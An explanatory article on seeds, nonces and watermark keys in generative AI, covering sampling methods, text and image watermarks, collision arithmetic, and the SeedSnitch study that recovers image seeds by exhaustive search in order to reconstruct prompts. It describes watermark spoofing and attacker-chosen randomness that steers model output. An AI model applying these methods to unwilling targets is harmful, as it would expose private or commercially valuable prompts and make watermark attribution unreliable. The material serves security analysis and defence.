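# Collision and predictability attacks on sampling seeds, nonces and watermark keys in AI systems

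## What seeds, nonces and watermark keys do in an AI system

Generative AI systems make many of their choices at random. A language model picks each word from a range of candidates, and an image model starts from random noise. Software usually stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random, instead of collecting true randomness for every choice. A nonce makes one message or output differ from the next, and a watermark key steers the random choices so that a provider can later recognise its model's output. These values are small, but they can determine a whole essay or picture. Anyone who learns or supplies them may be able to reproduce or steer the output, and two outputs that share them may come out alike when they should not.

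### From probabilities to a token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) puts the size of a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software then chooses one token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token and needs no randomness. Sampling uses random numbers to draw a token in proportion to the probabilities.

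Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a glass of" and only three tokens can follow: "water" with probability 0.5, "wine" with 0.3 and "milk" with 0.2. The simplest way to sample is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "water" covers 0 to 0.5, "wine" covers 0.5 to 0.8 and "milk" covers 0.8 to 1. The software draws a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.62 gives "wine". Over many draws, the fraction that gives each token approaches that token's probability.

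Gumbel-max sampling selects tokens with the same frequencies by a different method. It draws a separate uniform random number R for each token, converts it into Gumbel noise, G = −ln(−ln R), adds the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest total. If the draws are 0.62 for "water", 0.35 for "wine" and 0.90 for "milk", the totals are 0.04, −1.25 and 0.64, so it picks "milk". *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a watermark from Meta, writes the same rule more compactly as choosing the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. In this example, the values are 0.38, 0.03 and 0.59, so the choice is again "milk".

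Sander and colleagues prove that this rule picks each token with its assigned probability. Their proof uses the fact that −ln(R)/p behaves like the time until an alarm rings, if the alarm rings at an average rate of p. Three alarms run at the same time, at rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule picks the token whose alarm rings first. The chance that a particular alarm rings first equals its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here add up to 1, so the rule picks "milk", whose rate is 0.2, 20% of the time.

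Sander and colleagues call the two methods equivalent. They produce the same long-run frequencies but can give different results on a single draw. Both calculations above used the number 0.62, but one produced "wine" and the other produced "milk". Anyone who wants to replay an output therefore needs the sampling method as well as the seed. Together with the model's probabilities, these fully determine the output. *CertMark* (2026), another watermarking paper, likewise distinguishes the probabilities, which set the distribution, from the random numbers, which select the sample.

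### From noise to an image

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, the developers add random noise to real images in many small steps, and a neural network learns to predict the noise at each step. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to remove some of it, guided by the user's prompt.

*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how a seed becomes a picture in models such as Stable Diffusion, which work on a compressed version of the image. The seed starts a random number generator, which fills an array with normally distributed numbers. The array is typically 64 by 64 cells for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The network removes noise from the array, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. If the model, settings and prompt stay fixed, the seed determines the picture, and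 a different seed can produce one that looks entirely different. Mächtle and colleagues found that changing the seed affected standard measures of image similarity more than changing the prompt's style words did.

Software can also estimate the starting noise from a finished image, a process called inversion. An encoder compresses the image, and the software then runs the denoising process in reverse, calculating at each step which noisier array would have led to the present one. The estimate is imperfect because compression loses detail and the person running the inversion may not know the prompt. Inversion returns thousands of approximate numbers rather than the seed, so finding the seed requires trying candidates and comparing the noise each one generates with the estimate. Some image watermarks are hidden in the starting noise, so a detector can read them by inverting the image, without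 finding the seed.

### Generators, functions and the values that drive them

A pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) is a deterministic algorithm that expands a seed into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. For drawing pictures or running simulations, it is enough that the numbers pass statistical tests. The Mersenne Twister, which according to Mächtle and colleagues is the default generator of the PyTorch machine-learning library on ordinary processors, meets that standard. But anyone who sees enough of its raw output can work out its internal state and predict everything that follows. With a cryptographically secure PRNG, no feasible computation can use even a long stretch of output to predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss would, provided the seed is unguessable. If there are only 100,000 possible seeds, an attacker can try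 them all, even when the generator is secure.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a value of fixed length. It has no key, so anyone can compute it. Cryptographic hash functions make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output, or an input that produces a given output; ordinary hash functions only spread inputs evenly across the possible outputs. A pseudorandom function (PRF) adds a key. Anyone with the key can compute the function, and the same input always gives the same output. To everyone else, the outputs look like independent random numbers.

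Watermark designers rely heavily on that last property, but their code does not always provide it. *CertMark* uses a PRF with 64-bit outputs and, for its proofs, treats it as a perfectly random function, which is the standard idealisation. Sander and colleagues likewise describe their function as indistinguishable from randomness to anyone without the key. Their implementation multiplies the key and the token numbers by large primes, adds the products and mixes the bits of the result. This is fast and spreads the values evenly, but its security is not based on any problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The claim of indistinguishability probably holds for a casual observer, but is less likely to hold against a determined cryptanalyst.

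Unpredictability, secrecy and uniqueness are separate security requirements for seeds, nonces and watermark keys. A value is unpredictable if nobody can guess it before it appears, secret if nobody learns it afterwards, and unique if it never occurs twice. Lottery numbers must be unpredictable until the draw, but are then made public. Serial numbers are unique even though they are predictable. A nonce is a value that a system should use only once under a given key, so it often only needs to be unique. In text watermarking, the provider holds a long-lived secret key, which the software combines with some context, usually the last few tokens, to make a fresh watermark key for each sampling step.

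| Value | Secret? | Unpredictable? | Unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed of an ordinary sampler | If someone could gain by replaying the output | If the output must be hard to guess | If outputs should differ |
| Seed of a cryptographically secure PRNG | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nonce | No | Only in some protocols | Yes, under a given key |
| Secret key of a watermark | Yes | Yes | No, the provider reuses it across texts |
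| Watermark key | Yes | Yes, without the secret key | Ideally, one for each sampling step |

In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that a fixed secret key yields only a finite number of watermark keys, so with enough text some must repeat.

### Two families of text watermark

A generation-time watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens, with nothing added to the text. The context that goes into each watermark key is normally part of the text, so a detector with the secret key can rebuild the watermark keys without running the model.

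Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the red-green list. Before each token, the software hashes the preceding token and uses the result to seed a PRNG, which divides the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. In the strict version, the model can never write a red token. This is a problem when only one continuation makes sense, because "Obama" may be on the red list just after "Barack". The softer version adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens. This has little effect when one token is nearly certain, but makes green tokens more likely when several tokens are plausible.

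In the glass example, if "milk" is the only green token and δ = 2, the probability of "milk" rises from 20% to 65% and that of "water" drops from 50% to 22%. Changing the key at each step does not restore the original probabilities on average. If each of the three words is equally likely to be the green one, "water" still averages only about 42%, so the watermark changes what the model writes.

The other family leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the sampler's randomness with keyed randomness. Researchers call such a watermark distortion-free because, averaged over keys, every token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it. Wu and colleagues describe a simple example. The watermark key sets the order of the tokens along a line from 0 to 1, where each token takes up a length equal to its probability. The software then discards the lower half of the line and doubles the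 upper half. Suppose the model gives "water", "wine" and "milk" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In that order, their probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. In the reverse order, "water" fills the whole upper half and gets probability 1. The average of the two results is the original distribution. Every order has a reverse, so the average over all keys is also the original distribution. Each single key still strongly favours some words, and a detector can look for that.

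The best-known scheme in this family comes from Scott Aaronson. As *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) summarises it, a hash function turns the secret key and the last few tokens into a seed, and Gumbel-max sampling uses the numbers generated from that seed. The draws of 0.62, 0.35 and 0.90 in the example would then come from the key. SynthID-Text, the watermark in Google's Gemini, uses a tournament in which several candidate tokens are drawn from the model's distribution and paired off, and scores that depend on the key decide each round until one token is left.

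Unlike ordinary randomness, keyed randomness repeats when its inputs repeat. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that Gumbel-max with a fixed key always gives the same completion for the same prompt. Within one answer, a repeated phrase produces the same watermark key and therefore the same random draws, which can trap the text in a loop. Many systems therefore keep a context history, a record of contexts already used, and switch to ordinary sampling when a context recurs.

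Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *SOLO* that production systems use the distortion-free family, with SynthID-Text in Google's assistant and Gumbel-max sampling in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Google has released SynthID-Text as open source. Anthropic began watermarking the text of its Claude models in August 2026, when marking duties under the EU's AI Act took effect. Anthropic says the method adds no hidden characters and carries no information about the user. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, a secret key replaces standard randomness when Claude has several equally natural ways to continue. That sounds like the distortion-free family, but Anthropic has not published the details.

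### How a detector scores a text

Detection is a statistical test. The detector rebuilds the watermark key at each position, scores the token there, and compares the total score with what unmarked text would produce. The detector must use exactly the same settings as the generator. The example code on PyPI's *vllm sbw* page, which documents a red-green watermarking tool for vLLM, marks both the hash key and the green fraction as values that must match.

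For a red-green list the score is a count. In a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a passage of 36 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone writing without the list would hit about 9 green tokens, and the passage has 28. They put the odds of that happening by chance at roughly 6 in 10^14.

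The Gumbel-max detector looks up the number R that the key assigns to each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). In unmarked text, R is unrelated to the token, and the score averages 1 per token. The sampler favours tokens with a high R, so watermarked text scores higher. The "milk" in the example, with R = 0.90, scores 2.3. Averaged across all keys, a watermarked choice between three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores about 1.78. A hundred such choices would total about 178, while a hundred unmarked tokens would total about 100, give or take 10. A token to which the model gave probability 1 averages 1 with or without the watermark, so it doesn't help detection.

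The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. Whoever runs the detector sets this rate by choosing a threshold. Sander and colleagues show that the Gumbel score for unmarked text follows a gamma distribution exactly, so a threshold near 125 flags 1% of unmarked texts of 100 tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag texts with z > 4, which gives a rate of 3 in 100,000, or about 30 false accusations per million human essays.

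With a strict threshold, a detector also misses more watermarked text, and how much it misses depends on the kind of text. At z > 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages that a small model wrote as continuations of news-like text. Using vLLM's default watermark and a looser 1% false positive rate, Guo and colleagues detected only 30.6% of a model's answers to school mathematics problems, which leave little choice of words.

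All these rates are calculated as if the scores in a text were independent, but repeated phrases make them dependent. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name forty times gets forty green tokens from one random assignment. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that repeated hashes make the z-score imprecise and push the real false positive rate above the nominal one. The usual remedy is to count each repeated phrase once. Trying more secret keys also raises the false positive rate. As Wu and colleagues show, a detector that tries M keys, each with false positive rate p, flags an unmarked text with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M, which is 9.6% for ten keys at 1% each.

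### Four ways these values fail

It helps to distinguish four failures, because a defence against one often does nothing about another. A longer seed stops attackers from guessing it, but a system that uses the same long seed twice still repeats itself. Even the best generator doesn't help if an attacker can replace it.

A value can be guessable in advance when its seed comes from a clock, a counter or a narrow range, or when an operator keeps a published default. The sample code for the vLLM tool includes a number as its hash key, so if anyone deployed it unchanged, their secret key would be public. The damage depends on what the value protects. A guessable password or session identifier lets an intruder in, which compromises integrity and usually privacy. A guessable watermark key makes attribution unreliable, because an outsider can produce text that the detector wrongly credits to the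 provider, an attack researchers call spoofing.

An attacker who recovers a seed after generation works from the finished output and can take as long as the search needs. Mächtle and colleagues recovered the seeds of published images and used them to reconstruct the prompts. Prompts can be private, and some people sell them for a living, so the first harm is to privacy. Better seeds protect only future images, so those already online stay exposed.

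Requests can share a seed or key without an attacker's involvement. Two users may draw the same seed by accident, or the design may give the same watermark key to every request that reaches the same context. The main harm is that outputs become less varied. Guo and colleagues asked a watermarked model trivia questions ten times each under vLLM's default settings, and all ten short answers were identical for 99.9% of the questions, compared with 36% without the watermark. This misleads applications that treat agreement between answers as a sign of confidence, because the agreement then reflects the key rather than the model. In the same test, agreement predicted correctness no better than chance. Reusing a nonce in encryption can also compromise secrecy, and some image watermarks use encryption ciphers.

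Finally, the attacker may choose the value. In the three-word example, an attacker who can feed the line-based sampler the number 0.85 gets "milk" every time. The attack doesn't change the model's weights or its probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so inspecting the model would reveal nothing wrong. The output loses integrity because the attacker chose it, even though it looks like an ordinary sample.

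## How likely a guess or a collision is

An attacker who cannot choose a random value has to guess it, search for it or wait for it to repeat. How long this takes depends mainly on how many values are possible, and repeats happen much sooner than most people expect.

### The birthday bound

Suppose an image service picks a seed for each picture at random from 100,000 possible values. After about 370 pictures, there is an even chance that two of them share a seed. The same effect, called the birthday paradox, makes two people in a group of 23 more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. The chance of a match depends on the number of pairs, and 370 pictures form 68,265 pairs, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching.

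For the general formula, imagine drawing q times from N equally likely values. The second draw avoids the first with probability 1 − 1/N. If it does, the third draw has two values to avoid and succeeds with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. Multiplying these gives

P(no collision) = (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (q − 1)/N).

When x is small, 1 − x is very close to e^(−x). Replacing each factor in this way turns the product into a single exponential, exp(−q(q − 1)/2N), because 1 + 2 + … + (q − 1) equals q(q − 1)/2. For more than a handful of draws, q(q − 1) is almost q², so

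P(collision) ≈ 1 − exp(−q²/2N).

Setting this to one half gives q = √(2N ln 2), or about 1.18√N.

*The Birthday Problem*, a teaching appendix on cryptography, proves that the probability of a collision among q draws from N equally likely values lies between 1 − exp(−q(q − 1)/2N) and q(q − 1)/2N. For 23 people these limits are 50.0% and 69.3%, and the exact answer is 50.7%. When the probability is small, the two limits are nearly equal, so engineers often just use q²/2N, which quadruples when the number of draws doubles.

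| Possible values | Draws for a one-in-a-million chance of a collision | Draws for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Two draws already exceed it | About 370 |
| 32 bits (4.3 billion) | 93 | About 77,000 |
| 48 bits (2.8 × 10^14) | 24,000 | About 20 million |
| 64 bits (1.8 × 10^19) | 6.1 million | About 5 billion |
| 96 bits (7.9 × 10^28) | 4.0 × 10^11 | About 3.3 × 10^14 |

An image service with 32-bit seeds would therefore probably repeat a seed within its first 100,000 pictures. The repeat does little harm if the prompts differ. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values but raises the number of draws in the last column by only 41%, so doubling the number of draws takes two extra bits.

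### How small the risk has to be

A 50% chance of a collision is far too high for some systems, because a single collision can break their security. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), a widely used method of encrypting messages and detecting tampering, needs a different nonce for every message under the same key. The US standards agency NIST warns in its 2007 standard for GCM that even one repeat may let an attacker forge messages, and says that unique nonces are almost as important as the secrecy of the key. The standard limits the probability of a repeat to 2^−32, about one in 4 billion. Software that picks its nonces at random must use at least 96 random bits and may encrypt at most 2^32 messages with one key.

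The birthday formula gives a chance of about 2^64/2^97, or 2^−33, that 2^32 draws from 2^96 values will include a repeat. This is half the permitted maximum. The limit of 4.3 billion messages is about 77,000 times lower than the 50% point in the table.

Preuß Mattsson, in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*, argues that this limit is still too generous because it applies to each key separately, and an attacker who watches many keys can exploit whichever one repeats a nonce. Someone who collected 2^32 nonces under each of 2^33 keys, or 2^65 in total, would expect about one repeat, whereas people who use a cipher with a 128-bit key expect an attack to take about 2^128 steps. Preuß Mattsson therefore wants NIST to forbid random 96-bit nonces altogether. Collecting 2^65 messages is far beyond an ordinary eavesdropper, so this is more an argument about safety margins than a practical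 threat.

A counter avoids repeats until it runs out, provided that it doesn't restart from an old value after a power cut. Longer random nonces also help. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) acknowledges that the present limit can force busy applications to change keys often. It estimates that doubling the nonce to 192 bits would allow 2^64 messages with a repeat probability of about 2^−64.

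### Any match, one match or one of many

The √N rule applies only when a match between any two draws is enough for the attack. People often quote it for attacks that require matching a particular value, which takes far more work.

| What must match | Random draws for an even chance | With 64-bit values | Who needs this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two draws | 1.18√N | 5 billion | Someone waiting for a system to repeat a nonce, or looking for two files with the same hash |
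| One given value | 0.69N | 1.3 × 10^19 | Someone after a particular user's session or a particular image's seed |
| Any of T given values | 0.69N/T | 1.3 × 10^13 if T is 1 million | Someone who will accept any user's session or any image's seed |

For example, in a group of 23 people there is about an even chance that some pair shares a birthday, but you would need to meet 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours. An attacker who never repeats a guess does slightly better than the table shows, reaching an even chance of hitting a single target after N/2 guesses.

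Official ratings for hash functions show the same gap. NIST's *Hash Functions* rates SHA-1, an older function with a 160-bit output, at 160 bits of strength against someone trying to find an input for a given hash, but at less than 80 bits against someone looking for any two inputs that collide. The birthday bound limits collision strength to 80 bits, and cryptanalysts have found shortcuts that reduce it further.

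The number of targets matters just as much. At a million guesses a second, an attacker would need about 400,000 years for an even chance of hitting one particular 64-bit identifier. If a million identifiers were in use, an even chance of hitting any one of them would take about 148 days. An attacker who accepts a smaller chance of success needs less time. *128 bits of security*, on loup-vaillant.fr, estimates that searching for any of N keys among K possibilities, with a 1/C chance of success, takes about K/(NC) computations. For 2^40 keys of 128 bits and a one-in-a-million chance, that is about 2^68 computations.

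The attacker gets this saving only if they can check each guess against all the targets at once. A web server does this for them if it accepts any valid session identifier. An attacker with stolen hashes can do it with a lookup table, unless the system mixed a different public value into each hash. Each guess must then be computed separately for every target. Draft guidance from the IRTF, a research body that works alongside the internet's standards organisation, also covers an attacker who does part of the work offline before choosing a target. It notes that the acceptable risk may differ when the attacker cannot pick the victim. A one-in-a-million chance that some user's key fails is a different risk from the same chance for a particular user.

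An attacker who makes all the draws, for instance by hashing files on their own computer, can keep going until two match. An attacker waiting for a nonce to repeat depends on the provider to make the draws, and rate limits or key changes can keep the total well below √N. Spotting the repeat takes little computation in either case, because the attacker can store the values in a hash table and look up each new one as it arrives rather than compare every pair.

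### Meet-in-the-middle search

Checking guesses against many targets means comparing two lists, and sometimes an attacker can build both. Grenet shows in *Birthday bounds* that if each list holds q random values out of N, the chance that they share a value is at least 1 − exp(−q²/N). This formula lacks the 2 in the usual birthday formula because every value on one list can match every value on the other, giving q² pairs instead of about q²/2. An even chance of a match requires about 0.83√N values on each list.

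Meet-in-the-middle search uses such a comparison to find a secret that splits into two parts. If a program encrypts a message with one 56-bit key and then encrypts the result with another, trying every pair of keys would take up to 2^112 attempts. But an attacker who knows one message and its final encrypted form can encrypt the message with every possible first key and store the 2^56 results. They then decrypt the final form with every possible second key and look up each result in the store. The correct keys produce the same intermediate value, so the search takes about 2^57 cipher operations.

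In this attack the correct match is certain to appear, because the lists contain every possible key. The birthday arithmetic gives the number of false matches. If the intermediate value has 64 bits, the 2^112 pairs produce about 2^112/2^64 = 2^48 false matches. Testing all the matches on a second known message almost always leaves only the correct pair.

A meet-in-the-middle attack needs a lot of memory. Storing 2^56 intermediate values of 8 bytes each takes about 576 petabytes, not counting the keys. The attack also requires a secret whose two parts the attacker can process separately, so it doesn't work if every step of the computation depends on the whole secret. If the secret can be split this way, doubling its length adds very little protection against an attacker with enough storage.

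### When some values are more likely than others

So far every value has been equally likely. If value i has probability p_i, two independent draws match with probability Σp_i², the sum of the squared probabilities. This is 1/N for N equally likely values, and larger when the probabilities are unequal. In the earlier example, where the model gave "water", "wine" and "milk" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two ordinary samples match 38% of the time, compared with 33% if the three words were equally likely.

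Entropy expresses unpredictability in bits, but there are several kinds, and they answer different questions:

- Shannon entropy, −Σp_i log₂ p_i, measures how surprising the values are on average. It is the right measure for data compression.
- Collision entropy, −log₂ Σp_i², measures how rarely two draws match.
- Min-entropy, −log₂ of the largest p_i, measures how rarely the best single guess succeeds.

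For N equally likely values, all three equal log₂ N. Otherwise, Shannon entropy is the largest and min-entropy the smallest, and the gap between them can be very large.

A faulty program that should give every session a random 128-bit identifier might return the same default value one time in ten. The Shannon entropy of its identifiers is 115.7 bits, which looks nearly perfect, but the min-entropy is only 3.3 bits because an attacker who guesses the default gets in one time in ten. The average number of guesses needed would be just as misleading, because the nine sessions in ten with truly random identifiers make it astronomically large. An attacker can give up on a session after one wrong guess and move on to the next.

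The collision entropy is only 6.6 bits, so two identifiers match about once in every hundred pairs, and the program is more likely than not to repeat an identifier within 17 sessions. The birthday rule predicts 12 sessions when applied to the effective number of values, 1/Σp_i² = 100, but it is only approximate when a single value causes nearly all the collisions.

Anyone assessing a secret should therefore check its min-entropy. A secret can be long and highly random on average even though its most likely value is easy to guess. Passwords written by a language model carry the same risk.

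### Estimating the number of values from repeats

Repeats can also tell an outsider how many values a system draws from. A particular value escapes n draws with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. It therefore turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, and adding this up over all N values gives the expected number of distinct values:

D = N(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ).

With 100,000 possible seeds, 10,000 draws should yield about 9,516 different seeds. Even 100,000 draws should yield only about 63,200, because many seeds come up more than once.

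An observer who knows n and has counted D can solve the formula for N. Suppose 1,000 draws contain 950 different values, and so 50 repeats. The draws form about 500,000 pairs, so roughly one pair in 10,000 matches, which gives a first estimate for N of about 10,000. Solving the full formula numerically gives about 9,700. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how often they catch the same one again.

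The estimate is rough because the number of repeats would typically vary by about seven either way, which puts N somewhere between 8,400 and 11,300. If the observer sees no repeats, they can only set a lower limit. A thousand draws without a repeat would happen less than 5% of the time if N were below about 167,000, so N is probably larger than that, but the observer can't tell whether it is 200,000 or 2^128.

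When some values are more likely than others, counting repeats underestimates the full range, because repeats reflect the effective number of values. In the example of the faulty program, an observer who saw only a few sessions might conclude that there were about a hundred identifiers. Repeated outputs from a language model also don't always mean a repeated seed, since two different seeds can produce the same short answer.

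### User identifiers that match approximately

An exact match is too strict a test when software reads an identifier with errors. *Towards a Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Thietke, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Gaussian Shading, a watermark that hides a random user identifier in the starting noise of an image. The provider copies the identifier several times, encrypts the copies and uses the result to choose the noise. To find out who made an image, the provider inverts it, decrypts the recovered bits and combines the copies. Some bits may still be wrong, so the provider compares the result with every known identifier and reports a match when enough bits agree.

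Tolerating errors makes the effective range of identifiers much smaller. Preuß Mattsson gives a version of the birthday formula for numbers that lie within a distance d of each other. Each number has 2d + 1 values in its neighbourhood, counting itself, so the collision probability becomes about (2d + 1)q²/2N. The same reasoning works for bit errors if V, the number of bit strings that differ from a given identifier in at most r places, replaces 2d + 1. For identifiers of b bits,

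V = C(b, 0) + C(b, 1) + … + C(b, r),

where C(b, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of b.

If a provider uses 64-bit identifiers and accepts up to 8 wrong bits, two random identifiers match with a probability of about 1 in 3.6 billion, because about 5.1 billion of the 2^64 possible strings are within 8 bits of any identifier. The identifier is effectively less than 32 bits long. The chance that some two users' identifiers match reaches 50% at about 71,000 users, compared with 5 billion if every bit had to be right. Choosing the closest match instead of the first would usually still identify the right user in such a pair, because that user's identifier should differ from the recovered one in fewer places.

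Choosing the closest match does not prevent false matches for images that carry no watermark. Decrypting such an image gives essentially random bits, which match any particular user with the same probability of 1 in 3.6 billion. The calculation is the same as for an attacker searching for any of T values, but here a match can happen without an attack. With a million users, about one unmarked image in 3,600 would match somebody, and the provider could wrongly accuse that person of having made it.

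The number of comparisons can be far larger than the number of users. Thietke and colleagues point out that secure use of Gaussian Shading requires a new nonce for every image, so the provider has to store all the nonces and try each one when checking an image. With a million nonces and a million users, testing every combination would produce about 280 false matches for each unmarked image. If the provider also records which user each nonce belongs to, it compares each decrypted result with only one identifier, which brings the rate back to one false match per 3,600 unmarked images.

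Longer identifiers solve the problem better. A 256-bit identifier that tolerates the same proportion of errors, 32 wrong bits, still has an effective length of about 120 bits, which is enough for any realistic number of users and images. But the starting noise has a fixed size, so an identifier four times as long leaves room for only a quarter as many copies of each bit, and the provider will misread more bits.

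## Recovering an image generator's seed by exhaustive search

In September 2025, Mächtle and colleagues showed that an outsider can often recover the seed of an AI-generated picture from the picture alone. Their tool, SeedSnitch, tries every seed the software could have used and picks the one whose starting noise best fits the picture. The search is feasible because several popular image programs can produce at most 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) different starting noises, and some choose from only 100,000.

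Mächtle and colleagues wanted the seed because it helps a second tool, PromptPirate, reconstruct the prompt. To show what prompts are worth, they cite an estimate that the 50 biggest sellers on PromptBase, a prompt marketplace, sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months of 2022 for roughly $187,000 in total.

### Why there are so few seeds

Some programs draw their seeds from a narrow range. The reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an openly available image model, picks a whole number below 100,000, which gives only 16.6 bits of unpredictability.

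PyTorch's documentation allows seeds of up to 64 bits, but its generator for ordinary processors (CPUs) uses only the lower 32. This generator, the Mersenne Twister, has an internal state of 624 numbers. PyTorch's source code sets the first number to the lower 32 bits of the seed and calculates the other 623 from it with a fixed formula. Any two seeds that differ by a multiple of 2^32, such as 7 and 4,294,967,303, therefore produce identical noise. The code also stores the full seed and returns it on request, so a developer who checks it will see a 64-bit number and may assume that the generator uses all of it.

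Security specialists call this problem a small seed space. MITRE's *CWE-339*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses dating from 2006, gives the example of a program that generates a 128-bit encryption key from a 16-bit seed. An attacker needs to try only 65,536 seeds, not 2^128 keys. The entry recommends a 256-bit seed as a starting point.

### Matching noise to a picture

SeedSnitch first compresses the picture with the model's encoder. For a 512-by-512 picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the result is an array with 65,536 entries, the same number as the starting noise. For each candidate seed, the tool generates the noise and calculates its mean squared error (MSE) against the compressed picture:

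MSE = (1/n) Σ (z_i − ε_i)²,

where z_i is an entry from the picture, ε_i is the matching entry of the noise and n is the number of entries. The seed with the lowest MSE is the answer.

Expanding the square shows why this works. The MSE equals the average of z², plus the average of ε², minus twice the average of zε. The average of z² is the same for every candidate, and the average of ε² is always close to 1 because of how the software generates the noise. The ranking therefore depends mainly on the average of zε, which measures how much the noise and the picture rise and fall together. This average is close to zero for a wrong seed and larger for the right one, because the denoising process leaves traces of the noise it started from.

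SeedSnitch doesn't need the user's prompt for this calculation because it never generates an image. It also skips inversion, which is slower.

The traces are faint. In a test on 1,000 prompts, Mächtle and colleagues found an average MSE of 1.98 between the compressed picture and its true starting noise, compared with 2.00 for noise from an unrelated seed. The compressed picture is therefore almost useless as a copy of the noise, but it can still identify the seed because the comparison uses 65,536 numbers. With that many, the correlation between a picture and the noise from a wrong seed is typically within about 0.4% of zero, and the highest among 4.3 billion wrong seeds would be about 2.5%. A correlation of 4% with the right seed's noise would usually be enough to rank that seed first.

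Adding more candidates makes the correct seed only slightly harder to recognise. With 2^64 seeds, the best-matching wrong one would still reach only about 3.6%. Longer seeds protect a picture because the search takes too long.

Other research supports the basic finding. In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, Xu, Zhang and Shi (2025) had already trained a classifier to identify, with almost perfect accuracy, which of 1,024 seeds produced a picture. SeedSnitch needs no training and covers a far larger range of seeds. *NoisePrints* (2025), a proposal for proving who made a picture, also relies on a strong correlation between the starting noise and the finished image.

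Mächtle and colleagues first tried their method on 1,000 new pictures with seeds between 0 and 100,000. It found the right seed every time, in about 85 seconds per picture.

### The search on real pictures

The researchers then collected 895 Stable Diffusion 3.5 images from CivitAI, a website where people share AI-generated images: 640 from the Large variant, 179 from Medium and 76 from Turbo. The images' creators had published the seeds, so the researchers could check the seeds they recovered.

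For each picture, SeedSnitch had to pick out the true seed from among 100,000 random decoys. It succeeded for 95% of the pictures overall (94% for Large, 98% for Medium and 100% for Turbo). Going by these percentages, it failed on about 42 pictures, about 38 of them from Large.

Mächtle and colleagues did not establish what the failures had in common. They suspect that some creators edited their images afterwards, for example by redrawing part of them with an AI tool, or that the software used a different noise generator. The latter could happen if the noise was generated on a graphics card, where PyTorch uses a different generator. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

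Most of the published seeds were between 2^29 and 2^32, as would be expected of random 32-bit numbers, seven-eighths of which fall in that range. A smaller group was below about 512, and users had probably typed these by hand. A third group was between 2^42 and 2^50. Effectively, 95% of the seeds were within a 32-bit range, which is a separate result from the 95% success rate.

In a separate experiment, Mächtle and colleagues searched all 2^32 seeds for 50 of the pictures. They chose pictures already known to have CPU noise, downloaded them as ordinary JPEG files and ignored the published seeds. To save time, SeedSnitch compared only the first 8,192 noise values for each seed, then rechecked the best candidates with 32,768 values. It recovered all 50 seeds, taking about 140 minutes per picture on two Intel Xeon server processors.

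The paper's headline claim, that about 95% of seeds can be recovered in 140 minutes each, combines the two experiments. This is a reasonable estimate, but nobody ran the full search on all 895 pictures, which would have taken 87 days on the same machine. The 50 successes out of 50 are also consistent with a true success rate of 94%, and they came from pictures on which the method had already worked.

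The 140 minutes is the time for a full sweep, not an average. If the search stopped as soon as it found a clear match, it would take about 70 minutes on average. A full sweep in 140 minutes means testing about 511,000 seeds a second. At that speed, the time rises quickly with the length of the seed:

| Possible seeds | Time to try them all |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2^32 | 140 minutes |
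| 2^48 | 17 years |
| 2^64 | 1.1 million years |

A 48-bit seed would still be too short, since 100 such machines could finish the search in about two months. With a 64-bit seed, even a thousand machines would need more than 1,000 years. Mächtle and colleagues expect that better code would make their Python prototype much faster, so both searches could take less time than these estimates.

### How a known seed helps to reconstruct a prompt

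A typical image prompt names a subject and adds modifiers, such as "cinematic lighting" or an artist's name. The subject is usually easy to see in the picture, so a thief most wants to recover the modifiers. One approach is to guess a prompt, generate a picture from it, measure its similarity to the target and adjust the guess.

This feedback is unreliable when the seed is wrong, because even the correct prompt then gives a different-looking picture. Mächtle and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 prompts with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. Changing only one modifier in the prompt gave a median difference of about 0.4, while changing only the seed gave about 0.7.

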